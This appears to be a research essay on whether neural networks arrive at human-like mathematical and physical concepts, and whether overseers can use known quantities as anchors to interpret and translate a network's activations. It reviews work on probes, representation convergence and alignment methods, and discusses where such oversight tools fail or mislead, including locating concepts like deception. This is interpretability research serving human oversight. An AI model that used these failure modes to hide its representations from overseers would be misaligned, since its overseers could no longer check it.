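A decisive experiment would need a reader that has learned physics without exposure to human language, notation or drawings. Researchers could train a neural network entirely on measurements from a simulated world, where it would learn to predict how particles behave and could run its own experiments. They would choose that world's constants at random, making one particle, say, 1,207.4 times as heavy as another, so that no human text would contain the values. Someone who knew the laws of the simulated world but nothing about the network's internal workings would then write a message like Busch's.

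The message would end with instructions, such as "bring two of the heavier particles together," and the researchers would watch what the network did. Its actions are a better test than a translation, because the researchers don't have to interpret its answers. Some instructions should be ones the network would carry out incorrectly if it had misread the message in a plausible way.

The researchers would also give a second copy of the network the same message with constants from a different world. The arithmetic would still be correct, but the constants would not match anything this copy had measured. If only the first copy followed the instructions, the constants must have done what the first view says they do. If both copies learned the arithmetic but neither got further, that would favour the second view, at least for readers of this kind.

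Getting the network to read at all is the hard part, because training only on predicting particles doesn't teach it to treat a string of symbols as being about anything. Practice on other messages could teach it this, but it might also pick up the habits of the people who wrote them, which would make it unsuitable for the experiment. One way to limit this is to have a computer generate the practice messages in thousands of notations, excluding the one used in the final message.

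## Do AI systems arrive at the same mathematics and physics as people?

An experiment like that would work only if a network that learns to predict particles ends up with a quantity like mass that a message can refer to. Designers of self-describing messages have always assumed that their receivers have such concepts. Philosophers and scientists argued about this assumption long before anyone could test it by training a network.

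### Are some ideas unavoidable?

Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that any mind that searches for useful procedures, starting with simple ones, will find arithmetic, because nothing else that simple does the same job. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had once gone through the first few thousand Turing machines, extremely simple imaginary computers. Most of them stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

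Minsky also tried to change arithmetic slightly and found that he couldn't. If someone leaves out the number 4 and makes 2 + 2 equal 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once the rest of arithmetic is adjusted to fit, the numbers have the same properties under new names. Treating 139 and 145 as the same number means that 6 has to be zero and 4 + 5 has to be 3. This is how a six-hour clock would work, but Minsky thought the system useless for keeping track of real things.

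Minsky used the same idea to answer the worry that two people might mean different colours by "green" and never notice. He argued that one of the two meanings is probably far more complicated than the other, so both people will have learned the simpler one. This gives a receiver a rule for choosing between readings, which Lewis's natural meanings did not. But the rule helps only if sender and receiver find the same things simple, and Minsky warned that people are bad judges of simplicity. For example, standing on two feet feels easier to them than it is. He called his arguments "very weak" and expected them to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways.

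The parts of arithmetic may be less closely linked than Minsky thought. In *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, Narens (1997) notes that the standard axioms for the algebra of the real numbers are enough to prove that 2 × 3 = 6, along with every other sum and product of particular whole numbers. But no formula in their language defines the set of whole numbers, so the claim that there are infinitely many primes can't be stated in it. A civilization could do all its engineering calculations this way, so Narens advises against relying on primes to make contact. Neural networks also compute with continuous quantities, which makes the example more plausible.

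Narens has more confidence in geometry, because anyone who builds equipment has to move rigid objects around. But the same geometry can be built from different basic notions, so two civilizations could agree on every theorem and still have no basic term in common. Mathematicians have built Euclidean space from points and lines, from a single relation that holds when three points form an isosceles triangle, and from solid balls and containment.

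The philosopher Nicholas Rescher went further in the same 1985 book as Minsky. His *Extraterrestrial Science* describes science as a transaction between nature and an inquirer, whose body, senses and culture help shape the science. He concluded that people could not understand the science of remote aliens from their own standpoint.

The physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner return to the question in their 2025 book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* In an excerpt, *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, they point out that blacksmiths made excellent swords, and bakers excellent bread, for centuries before anyone knew what was happening at the microscopic level. A civilization might therefore have advanced technology without the science that Sagan expected to go with it. Johnston (2025), in *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?*, reports that the book adds four terms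 to Drake's equation for the number of civilizations that people might contact. The terms cover whether a civilization has science, whether people could communicate with it, whether it asks questions that are meaningful to people, and whether the answers would be useful.

Whiteson and Warner think the most important question is whether aliens want explanations at all. Human blacksmiths at least made up stories about why their methods worked. A network trained only to predict is under less pressure to find explanations, because its training rewards only correct predictions. It might still learn the explanation if that were the easiest way to predict well.

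### What two systems can have in common

Suppose one astronomer predicts eclipses from Newton's law of gravitation, and another predicts them from old records, because similar eclipses recur about every 18 years. They give the same answers, but the records contain no masses or forces. A third astronomer, who also uses Newton's law but solves the equations by another method, shares the first one's variables as well as the answers.

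The sender and receiver of a primer must agree on answers from the first line, because the receiver has to see that 2 + 3 = 5 is true. They must also share variables once the primer gets to physics. Busch's message gives the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, which means nothing to a receiver that has no separate quantity for mass. The receiver also has to be able to use that quantity, since something that correlates with mass inside a network may play no part in the network's predictions. The sender and receiver never need to share a procedure, so the receiver can add by any method.

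### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to add on a clock with 59 hours. An untrained network represents the numbers as 59 labels in no particular order, each with its own list of adjustable values. In the networks the researchers studied most closely, training arranged these labels in circles.

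A network can then add in at least two ways. On an ordinary twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30° further round than the one before. The "clock" procedure adds the two angles and reads off the hour. The "pizza" procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds its direction from the centre:

| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Midpoint's distance from centre (radius 1) |
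|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 0° and 30° | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 390°, or 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 150° and 240° | 390°, or 30° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | 240° | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60° and 240° | 300° | none | 0 |

The directions 15° and 195° lie on one line through the centre, and every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on that line. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, like working out which slice of a pizza an olive is on.

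The pizza procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then at the centre, where all the lines meet. On a clock with 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

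Zhong and colleagues could tell the procedures apart by the score that a network gives each possible answer *c*. With *a*, *b* and *c* as angles, the two procedures predict:

```
clock:   score = cos(a + b − c)
pizza:   score = |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)
```

A pizza network, unlike a clock network, should give its answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. For one network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for only 75%. Which procedure a network learned depended partly on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each part of its input. Attention makes it easy to multiply, which the clock procedure requires. When the experimenters held the attention constant, the networks tended to learn the pizza procedure.

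Many networks did neither. Among one-layer networks that added perfectly, only 34% had arranged the numbers in clean circles, by a strict test. Among those with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% had. The other arrangements included straight lines and three-dimensional curves that Zhong and colleagues did not try to explain. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" and cites seven studies, including Zhong's.

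Other researchers think the difference between clock and pizza is superficial. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks carry out a rough version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and a few circles together leave just one. McCracken and colleagues compare clock and pizza to two programs that implement the same algorithm but store their data differently.

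Several of the same researchers then re-examined the networks, including some that Zhong and colleagues had published. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined all the neurons that belong to one circle together, in hundreds of networks. They found that the first layer of a supposed clock network contains the same flat disc of midpoints as a pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in both. A simpler kind of network, which received the two numbers side by side, produced a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead. Since flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc, they conclude that all the networks use one family of shapes.

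This corrects Zhong's account of the clock networks. The networks also look more alike here because they are described more abstractly, and any two networks that add correctly look the same if described abstractly enough. Some of the remaining differences would matter to an overseer who wanted to read the activations. For example, 10 + 3 and 3 + 10 are different points on the torus but the same point on the disc, so the overseer could not tell from the disc which number came first. The mathematics also assumes that each neuron's response rises and falls like a wave around the circle, which may not hold for the networks in which Zhong found no circles.

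None of this would matter to someone writing a primer, because every one of these networks gives 10 + 3 = 1 (modulo 12). But the experimenters supplied the correct sums, so the agreement can't show that a searching mind would find arithmetic unprompted, as Minsky believed. The experiments do show that the right answer reveals little about the method that produced it. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, whose central construction was unexpected, is a much grander example.

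### Predicting orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would get from predicting orbits to Newton's law by itself.

They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a measure of fit where 1 is the maximum, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

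Their test for Newton's law relies on how a network generalises. If researchers train it a little further on a few examples of a new task, it has to fill in the rest, and the way it does so reveals which situations it treats as alike. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun a simple combination of their masses and the distance between them:

```
F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²
```

A network that already used these variables should therefore pick up the force from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. In five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them wrong. Here are three:

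```
F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))
```

A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison seems somewhat unfair, because the orbits contain very little information about a planet's mass. Light and heavy planets follow practically the same path around a much heavier sun. A heavy planet makes the sun wobble more, but Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.005 of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is less than the simulation's rounding step of about 0.014. The network's failure to recover the mass is therefore little evidence that it lacked Newton's law. A fairer test would have asked for the planet's acceleration, which doesn't depend on its mass. Even so, a network that lacked only the planet's mass should still have made the force fall with the square of the distance,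 and two of the three formulas above don't contain the distance at all.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of the board game Othello, which list the moves and so determine the board. The networks nearly always continued with a legal move. When further trained to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They had apparently kept as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. This is good evidence that a system can get the right answers without the variables a person would use.

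A network can avoid this gap. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the original failure as still unclear, and looks for the built-in preferences that would lead a transformer to the same law. But if a network needs people's help to arrive at human physics, a sender can't assume that an unfamiliar system has arrived at it.

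Lincos would have this difficulty with its unit of mass, because the receiver needs a value for the strength of gravity. The orbit network could predict the motion of every planet the sender described without having that value.

### Do different models converge?

Researchers can also look for shared variables by comparing networks with one another, without deciding beforehand what those variables should be. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes it as the claim that as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge on one that reflects the statistical structure of the world. If so, the representations of a model trained on pictures and one trained on text should become more alike.

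The usual way to measure this compares neighbours. Researchers might give a vision model 1,000 photographs and a language model the captions. For each photograph, they list the ten others whose activations are most similar. They make the same kind of list for the captions and count the items on both lists:

```
agreement = average over all items of (shared neighbours / 10)
```

Two unrelated models would score about 1% by chance. Other measures compare all the distances at once. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also mentions stitching, a more demanding test in which researchers join the front of one network to the back of another and check whether the combination works.

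Chance can produce scores much higher than 1% on some measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores tend to rise as networks get wider or deeper, whatever they have learned. Depth can raise the score, for example, when researchers report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs to choose from, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the items, so that photographs were no longer paired with their own captions, and used the scores from the shuffled data to correct the real ones.

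After this correction, most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement about neighbours still grew with model size, while agreement about distances did not. Two models might both place a wolf among the animals nearest to a dog without agreeing on how near it is. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim that models converge on neighbours the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

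Later work mostly supports the trend but interprets it more narrowly. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models still align better with vision models, provided that the captions are clean and informative. However, a vision model and a language model still agree far less than two models of the same kind do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests using a set of tests instead of looking for a single score. Two models might match on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between items, and the set of tests they pass would describe what they share.

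*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about. This resembles Newman's point that knowing a pattern reveals little unless one also knows which relation forms it. Newman's objection has less force here, because researchers know which photograph each activation came from. But a list of neighbours wouldn't show why a model puts dogs next to wolves. One model could do so because they look alike, and another because people write about them in similar ways.

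A bigger problem for the first view is that people produced the data. They took the photographs, wrote the captions, and chose what to photograph and what to mention. Models that learn from both may be converging on a human description of the world. AlphaZero's human-like chess concepts are a better example of independent convergence, although people invented the game.

### Models of molecules and materials

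Molecules exist whether or not anyone describes them, so models of matter seem a better test. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). Some take a molecule as a string of letters, such as CCO for ethanol, and others take the positions of its atoms. The comparison also included protein models and general language models.

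The string-based and position-based models agreed more closely about small molecules than the best-matched vision and language models had in earlier work. Materials models also became more similar to the most accurate one as their energy predictions improved. The main measure compared neighbours, the type of measure that held up best in Gröger's re-test. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models are learning "a common underlying representation of physical reality".

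Edamadaka and colleagues' own results give several reasons for caution. One family of models, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other accurate models. They suspect that it would transfer badly to other molecules, and it does perform much worse than the best competing model on a broader test. Even so, it didn't need the other models' representation to make good predictions for the small molecules.

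When the researchers tested the materials models on large molecules unlike anything in their training, nearly all of them performed poorly, yet their representations carried almost the same information because they were all missing the same things. Models can therefore agree without having found the right variables, and an overseer who checked one system by comparing it with another could be badly misled.

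On familiar materials, models trained on the same data resembled each other more than models with the same design did. The energies in those data came mostly from computer calculations based on quantum mechanics, so human physics had already shaped what the models learned. The results show that different designs can extract similar information from such data, but not that a system would reach human physics from raw measurements.

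### A world with unfamiliar laws

Researchers could test that by simulating a world whose laws differ from ours and giving networks of many designs only the positions of objects over time. Each object would have a hidden property that, somewhat like mass, affects both how hard the object is to push and how strongly it pulls on others.

The researchers would train some networks only on light objects circling a very heavy one, where the light objects' own values of the property make no visible difference. They would train the rest on collisions and objects of similar weight pulling on each other as well, where predicting well requires the property or something equivalent. Once all the networks predicted accurately, the researchers would give each a few examples of a new task that depends on the property, as Vafa and colleagues did with force. They would compare each network's learning speed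 with that of a network given the property directly.

Networks that had seen only the light objects should do badly, which would confirm that the task itself doesn't reveal the property. If the others all learned quickly, regardless of their design, accurate prediction in a varied enough world leads to the same variables, and a primer could refer to them. If some predicted just as well but learned slowly, Rescher would be right about at least some inquirers, and a sender would have to find out which quantities a particular receiver uses before writing a message that relies on them.

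## Can known quantities serve as anchors inside a neural network?

The receiver of a radio message has to work out which of its own concepts match the sender's. With a neural network, the overseer can do this matching instead. The overseer gives the network inputs with known values, such as the number 37, the year 1969 or the city of Paris, and looks for a pattern in the activations that varies with the value. If the search succeeds, the known values serve as anchors, as hydrogen does on the Voyager cover, and might help the overseer locate other concepts.

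### Reading a known quantity with a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe, which predicts a quantity *y* by multiplying each number in an activation by a weight and adding the results. For an activation of *d* numbers, *a*₁ to *a*_d:

```
predicted y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b
```

A computer picks the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimize the squared errors on known examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. The overseer then tests the probe on examples the computer didn't use.

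Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the Llama-2 language models nearly 40,000 place names, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places not used in training. They accounted for 84% of the variation in the years in which historical figures died, but only 36% for locations within New York City. More flexible probes did little better.

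A probe has thousands of weights, so it may learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a second probe on random labels, which only the probe could have learned. They call the difference in accuracy between the two probes selectivity. A probe that got 95% of the real labels right and 90% of the random ones would have a selectivity of only five points. For numerical values, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the examples and compares the errors:

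```
error reduction = 1 − (error with true values / error with shuffled values)
```

If a probe misses by 500 kilometres on average, and one trained on shuffled coordinates misses by 5,000, the score is 0.9.

Shuffling doesn't rule out the possibility that a network represents only which country a place is in, and that the probe learns each country's latitude during training. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time and tested the probe on it. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct spot than the place itself. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this share from 7% to 16%, while guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents geography in its own coordinates,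 and that the probe memorises the conversion to human ones.

Even an untrained network can pass a probe test. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, used probes to read the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes from a vision model. The probes accounted for 88% of the variation with the trained model and 33% with an untrained copy, which rose to 66% with a better-tuned penalty. With enough random features, some combination will match almost any smoothly varying quantity. On scenes drawn in another style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. An overseer should therefore compare a probe with one fitted to an untrained copy of the network, and test both in unfamiliar conditions.

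A probe can also miss a quantity that the network represents. Linear probes had only roughly recovered numbers, which seem the safest anchors, from language models. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) suspected that these probes assumed the wrong structure. They built one that looks for several waves of different lengths in the vectors that represent the numbers 0 to 999. Together the waves identify a number, much as clock hands turning at different speeds give the time. In nearly every model, the probe identified numbers it had not seen in training almost perfectly. It got none right when they shuffled the vectors.

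The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which makes only about one mistake in 2,000 additions but doesn't arrange its numbers in this wave pattern. An overseer who relied on the wave probe would wrongly conclude that this model handles numbers poorly. Similarly, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes did poorly at recovering the results of sums, while other probes succeeded. To find an anchor, the overseer therefore has to guess both which quantity a network represents and what form the representation takes.

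### Lining up two networks

A probe needs examples with known values, and most concepts have no scale on which to measure them. The overseer can instead compare the unfamiliar network with one that people understand better, such as a language model in which researchers have already located many concepts. Items that both networks represent serve as anchors. The overseer looks for a rotation or reflection that brings the anchors' activations in one network as close as possible to those in the other, then applies it to the rest of the first network's activations.

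Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem. *Rotate2Think* (2026) sets out the solution, which Schönemann published in 1966:

1. Subtract each network's average activation, so that both sets centre on zero.
2. List the anchors' activations as the rows of two tables, *A* and *B*, in the same order.
3. Multiply the tables to get *M* = *B*ᵀ*A*, and split *M* into a rotation or reflection, a stretch and another rotation or reflection: *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ.
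4. Discard the stretch, Σ. The best map is *W* = *UV*ᵀ.

Suppose the activations in each network consist of just two numbers, already centred. The anchors are "seven" and "1969", and the overseer wants to find "diamond" in network B.

| Item | Network A | Network B, if rotated | Network B, if mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seven" | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| "1969" | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | (4, −3) |
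| "diamond" | (5, 10) | (−5, 10) | (11, −2) |

The overseer first finds "seven" at (3, 4) in network B. A rotation of about 53° would put it there, but so would a reflection, and the two disagree about "diamond". Next the overseer finds "1969" at (−4, 3), which only the rotation explains. The Procrustes calculation gives the same result:

```
M = | 15  −20 |  =  25 × | 0.6  −0.8 |        W = | 0.6  −0.8 |
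    | 20   15 |          | 0.8   0.6 |            | 0.8   0.6 |
```

This can also be seen without matrices. In network A, "diamond" equals "seven" plus twice "1969". The same combination in network B is (3, 4) + 2 × (−4, 3) = (−5, 10).

### How many anchors are enough?

The recipe works in any number of dimensions. Anchors are independent if none of them is a combination of the others. With *d* independent anchors in *d* dimensions, every activation is a combination of the anchors, so their positions in network B determine where every other activation goes.

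With *d* − 1 anchors, one direction remains at right angles to all of them. A rotation or reflection preserves lengths and angles, so it must either keep this direction or reverse it. Both maps fit the anchors equally well, and they are mirror images of each other, as in the Ozma problem. With *d* − 2 anchors, a plane remains, and it can turn through any angle.

Each Llama-2 activation is a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. If an overseer had 1,000 independent anchors for the smallest model, any rotation of the remaining 3,096 dimensions would fit them equally well, and specifying one takes about 4.8 million numbers. The Procrustes formula would still return a single map without warning, filling in the missing part arbitrarily.

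Collecting more numbers may not help. If a network arranged all its numbers around one circle, a million of them would provide only two independent anchors. The wave probe of Kadlčík and colleagues used no more than 100 directions to tell a thousand numbers apart. Dates, distances and masses would add some directions, but probably far fewer than the number of items.

An overseer may not need every direction, though, because activations tend to vary much more in some directions than in others. A few hundred well-chosen anchors could place most items roughly. A single undecided reflection would barely move a typical item in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But it would matter a great deal for a concept that lay along the undecided direction, and the overseer cannot know beforehand which concepts do.

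### Why real networks are not exact rotations of one another

Training rewards a network for its outputs and doesn't require its activations to have the same distances and angles between them as another network's. The activations may not even contain the same number of values. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of two image classifiers, one of which represents a Persian cat with 512 numbers and the other with 2,048. Two networks may also encode different distinctions, and then no map between them can recover what one has left out.

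A rotation can still be a good approximation. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied language models that were each trained on text in a single language. They used translated sentences as anchors to fit a rotation from the English model's activations to the German model's. More flexible maps, which could also stretch and bend the space, reproduced the German activations more closely but were worse at identifying the matching sentence. The angles between activations seem to be much of what the models share.

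The experimenters also took the English model's activation from a question about a capital city, rotated it, and substituted it for the German model's activation. In most cases, the German model switched to the English model's answer. This is better evidence than a close fit because it shows that the German model could use the rotated activation. However, the anchors were ordinary sentences on many subjects, a much broader set than numbers and physical quantities.

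### Describing items by their similarity to anchors

The overseer can also skip the rotation. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace each activation with a list of its similarities to the anchors:

```
r(x) = ( cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_k) )
```

Here *a*₁ to *a*_k are the activations of the *k* anchors, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two activations. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example above, "diamond" becomes (0.45, 0.89) in both networks, because rotations and reflections leave angles unchanged. Each list is like a definition in a primer.

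The lists of similarities to the anchors have the same length in both networks, even if the activations don't. Moschella and colleagues tested these lists on about 20,000 English words in FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that represent words as vectors. The original vectors were useless for matching words between the systems. With 300 random words as anchors, a word's closest match in the other system was usually the same word.

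They also trained a classifier to judge whether English product reviews were positive or negative, then gave it reviews that a separate Spanish model had processed. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 44 with the original activations and 83 with the lists, compared with about 90 for English reviews. The anchors were reviews translated from English. Using Wikipedia sentences instead still gave a score of 79, so the anchors don't have to come from the same subject as the items. With Japanese, the score reached only 66.

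The method assumes that angles between corresponding activations are the same in both networks, and it still needs enough anchors. Every activation at right angles to all the anchors becomes the same list of zeros. If a network represented deception in a direction unrelated to any number or physical quantity, the lists would omit it.

### Aligning networks without anchors

Researchers have tried to match sets of activations by their shapes, without any known pairs. Similarly, someone with two maps of the same island, only one of which names the towns, can turn the unlabeled map until the coastlines match. This works if the coast is irregular, but a perfectly round island would fit at any angle.

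In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present vec2vec, a method for translating between models that turn a text into a single vector. They train a translator on a million vectors from each of two models, using different texts for each model. They also train a second network to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make the two indistinguishable. The translator must also preserve the similarities between texts, and a vector translated to the other model and back must end up close to where it started. In the pair of models they examined, dropping either of these two requirements reduced the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

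In one test, the translators had to pick the matching vector from 8,192 candidates. For texts like those used in training, and models from different families, they chose correctly 82% to 100% of the time. The range was 1% to 60% for medical records, and 0% to 72% for translation to or from CLIP, a model also trained on images. Even in the worst results on medical records, the translators ranked the correct vector well above chance, so they had learned something that carries over. But a translator that works on encyclopedia text can still fail on hospital notes, and an overseer who had tested it only on encyclopedia text wouldn't know.

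Training was also unstable, so the experimenters trained several translators for each pair of models and kept the best. The share of correct matches fell from 92% to 81% when they cut the number of vectors from one model to 50,000, and to 1% when they cut it to 10,000.

Matching vision models with text models is harder. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) used seven vision representations and three text models. They fitted rotations on photographs and captions, but none of the captions belonged to any of the photographs. When they fitted each pair of models separately, 68 of 105 attempts failed. They then combined all the vision representations into one space and all the text models into another, and fitted a single rotation between the two spaces. None of the 105 results failed.

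The result is impressive because the vision models had not learned from captions, but the maps are rough. They gave the correct subject of a picture only 19.6% of the time on average across ten image collections, up from 10.9% for the separate fits. Yin and colleagues also warn that the measure of fit can be high even when the matches are wrong. Pooling also requires several models on each side, and an overseer may have only one system of the unfamiliar kind.

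### When can translation work without a dictionary?

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when anyone could translate whale communication without any known translations. Their learner rates the plausibility of the English text that many possible translators produce, using a language model for example, and picks the translator whose output is most plausible overall. A translator that turned "reef" into "ocean basin" might still produce a plausible sentence, but would eventually produce an implausible story about crowds of sea turtles in the deep ocean.

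Their main example uses facts about which animals eat which. Suppose that the only English sentence with the same animal twice is "sharks eat sharks", and that the only such Welsh sentence contains "siarc" twice. Then "siarc" is probably "shark", and the animals that sharks eat are the next to identify. For randomly generated facts, they prove that the share of mistranslated sentences is at most about:

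```
log n / (α²d)  +  (1/α) × √(r log n / m)
```

The source language has *r* animals and the target language *n*, with an average of *d* facts about each animal. The agreement between the two sets of facts, *α*, ranges from 0 to 1, and *m* is the number of sentences the learner has seen. More sentences shrink the second term but not the first, which shrinks as the number of facts per animal grows. Richer languages are therefore easier to translate. If the agreement is half as high, the learner needs four times as many facts per animal to keep the first term the same.

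The theorem holds only if the correct translator is among the candidates and different sentences have different translations. Even then, the learner may need an impractical amount of computation. The candidates also differ only in how they match the animals, so the theorem assumes that "eats" corresponds to "eats". This assumption supplies the definite relation that Newman said a pattern needs before it can convey much.

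The plausibility rating is a bigger problem for an overseer, because it must never rule out a correct translation, and a correct translation must exist. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who speaks both English and whale but might have to translate some calls as "(something about echolocation)". An AI system's unfamiliar concepts would leave the same kind of gap in a translation. Goldwasser and colleagues also acknowledge that two speakers could use a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural, as in Juba and Sudan's example of swapped directions.

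### Do anchors from physics reach other concepts?

Numbers and physical quantities make good anchors because people know their values. But an overseer would want to use the map for concepts that are nothing like them, and a good fit on the anchors doesn't show that the map works for those concepts. The experiments with Wikipedia anchors and medical records point to different conclusions, and neither tested whether a map fitted to concepts like "seven" also works for concepts like "promise".

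Two language models trained separately would allow a direct test, because people can establish the right matches from the words. Researchers would sort several thousand words into groups, such as numbers and physical quantities, materials, animals, tools, social roles, emotions and moral terms. They would then:

1. Fit a map between the two models using only the first group.
2. Translate each word in the other groups and check whether it lands closest to the right word among, say, 1,000 candidates.
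3. Repeat this with the same number of anchors drawn from all the groups, leaving out the words to be tested.
4. Repeat it with the physical anchors shuffled, to see what chance would give.

A primer made of known quantities would be worth trying on less familiar systems if the map placed "promise" and "deception" almost as accurately with physical anchors as with mixed ones. If physical anchors worked no better than shuffled ones, the map would be useless for those two concepts, even if it placed masses and distances well.

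The translation could fail for two reasons, and the researchers could tell which by measuring how much of each word's activation can be expressed as a combination of the physical anchors. If very little of the activation for "promise" can be, the anchors don't cover the right directions, and the overseer needs other kinds of anchors. If most of it can be and the translation still fails, the two models relate promises to physical things differently, so more physical anchors wouldn't help.

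The researchers should also put the translated activations into the second model, as Zhou and colleagues did, and check that its answers change in the expected way. Success would still be only weak evidence that the method would work on a system that never learned from language, since both models would have learned from human writing, where measurements and promises appear in the same texts. A harder test would pair a language model with a vision model trained without captions, using pictures whose subjects people can name. That would work for tools and animals, but it would be harder for abstract concepts such as promises, which are difficult to show in a picture.

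## Can definitions in physics reach the concepts that overseers ask about?

A concept that is hard to show in a picture might still be possible to define, and designers of self-describing messages rely on definitions. The following sequence of definitions starts with hydrogen and ends with something the vault's owner would want to know.

| Step | Definition | What the receiver also needs |
|---|---|---|
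| Hydrogen | The atom that emits the 21-centimetre wave | An instrument that detects the wave |
| Proton | The nucleus of that atom | A model in which atoms have parts |
| Carbon | Any atom with six protons in its nucleus | The idea that neutrons don't matter here |
| Diamond | Carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms | A rule for what counts as a bond |
| "The diamond is still in the vault" | No exact one | Ways to recognise a vault and to follow one object through time |
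| "Nobody has been deceived about the diamond" | No exact one | People, beliefs, and the ways people come to have false ones |

The first three definitions are exact, though the third already involves a choice. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and is radioactive, but it forms the same bonds, so chemists count it as carbon.

The definition of diamond comes from Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, which doesn't define "bonded" exactly. The definition is better for measuring how much diamond there is than for testing whether something is a diamond, which it does poorly. One in five carbon atoms in Plexiglas is bonded to four other carbon atoms, while the atoms on a diamond's surface are not.

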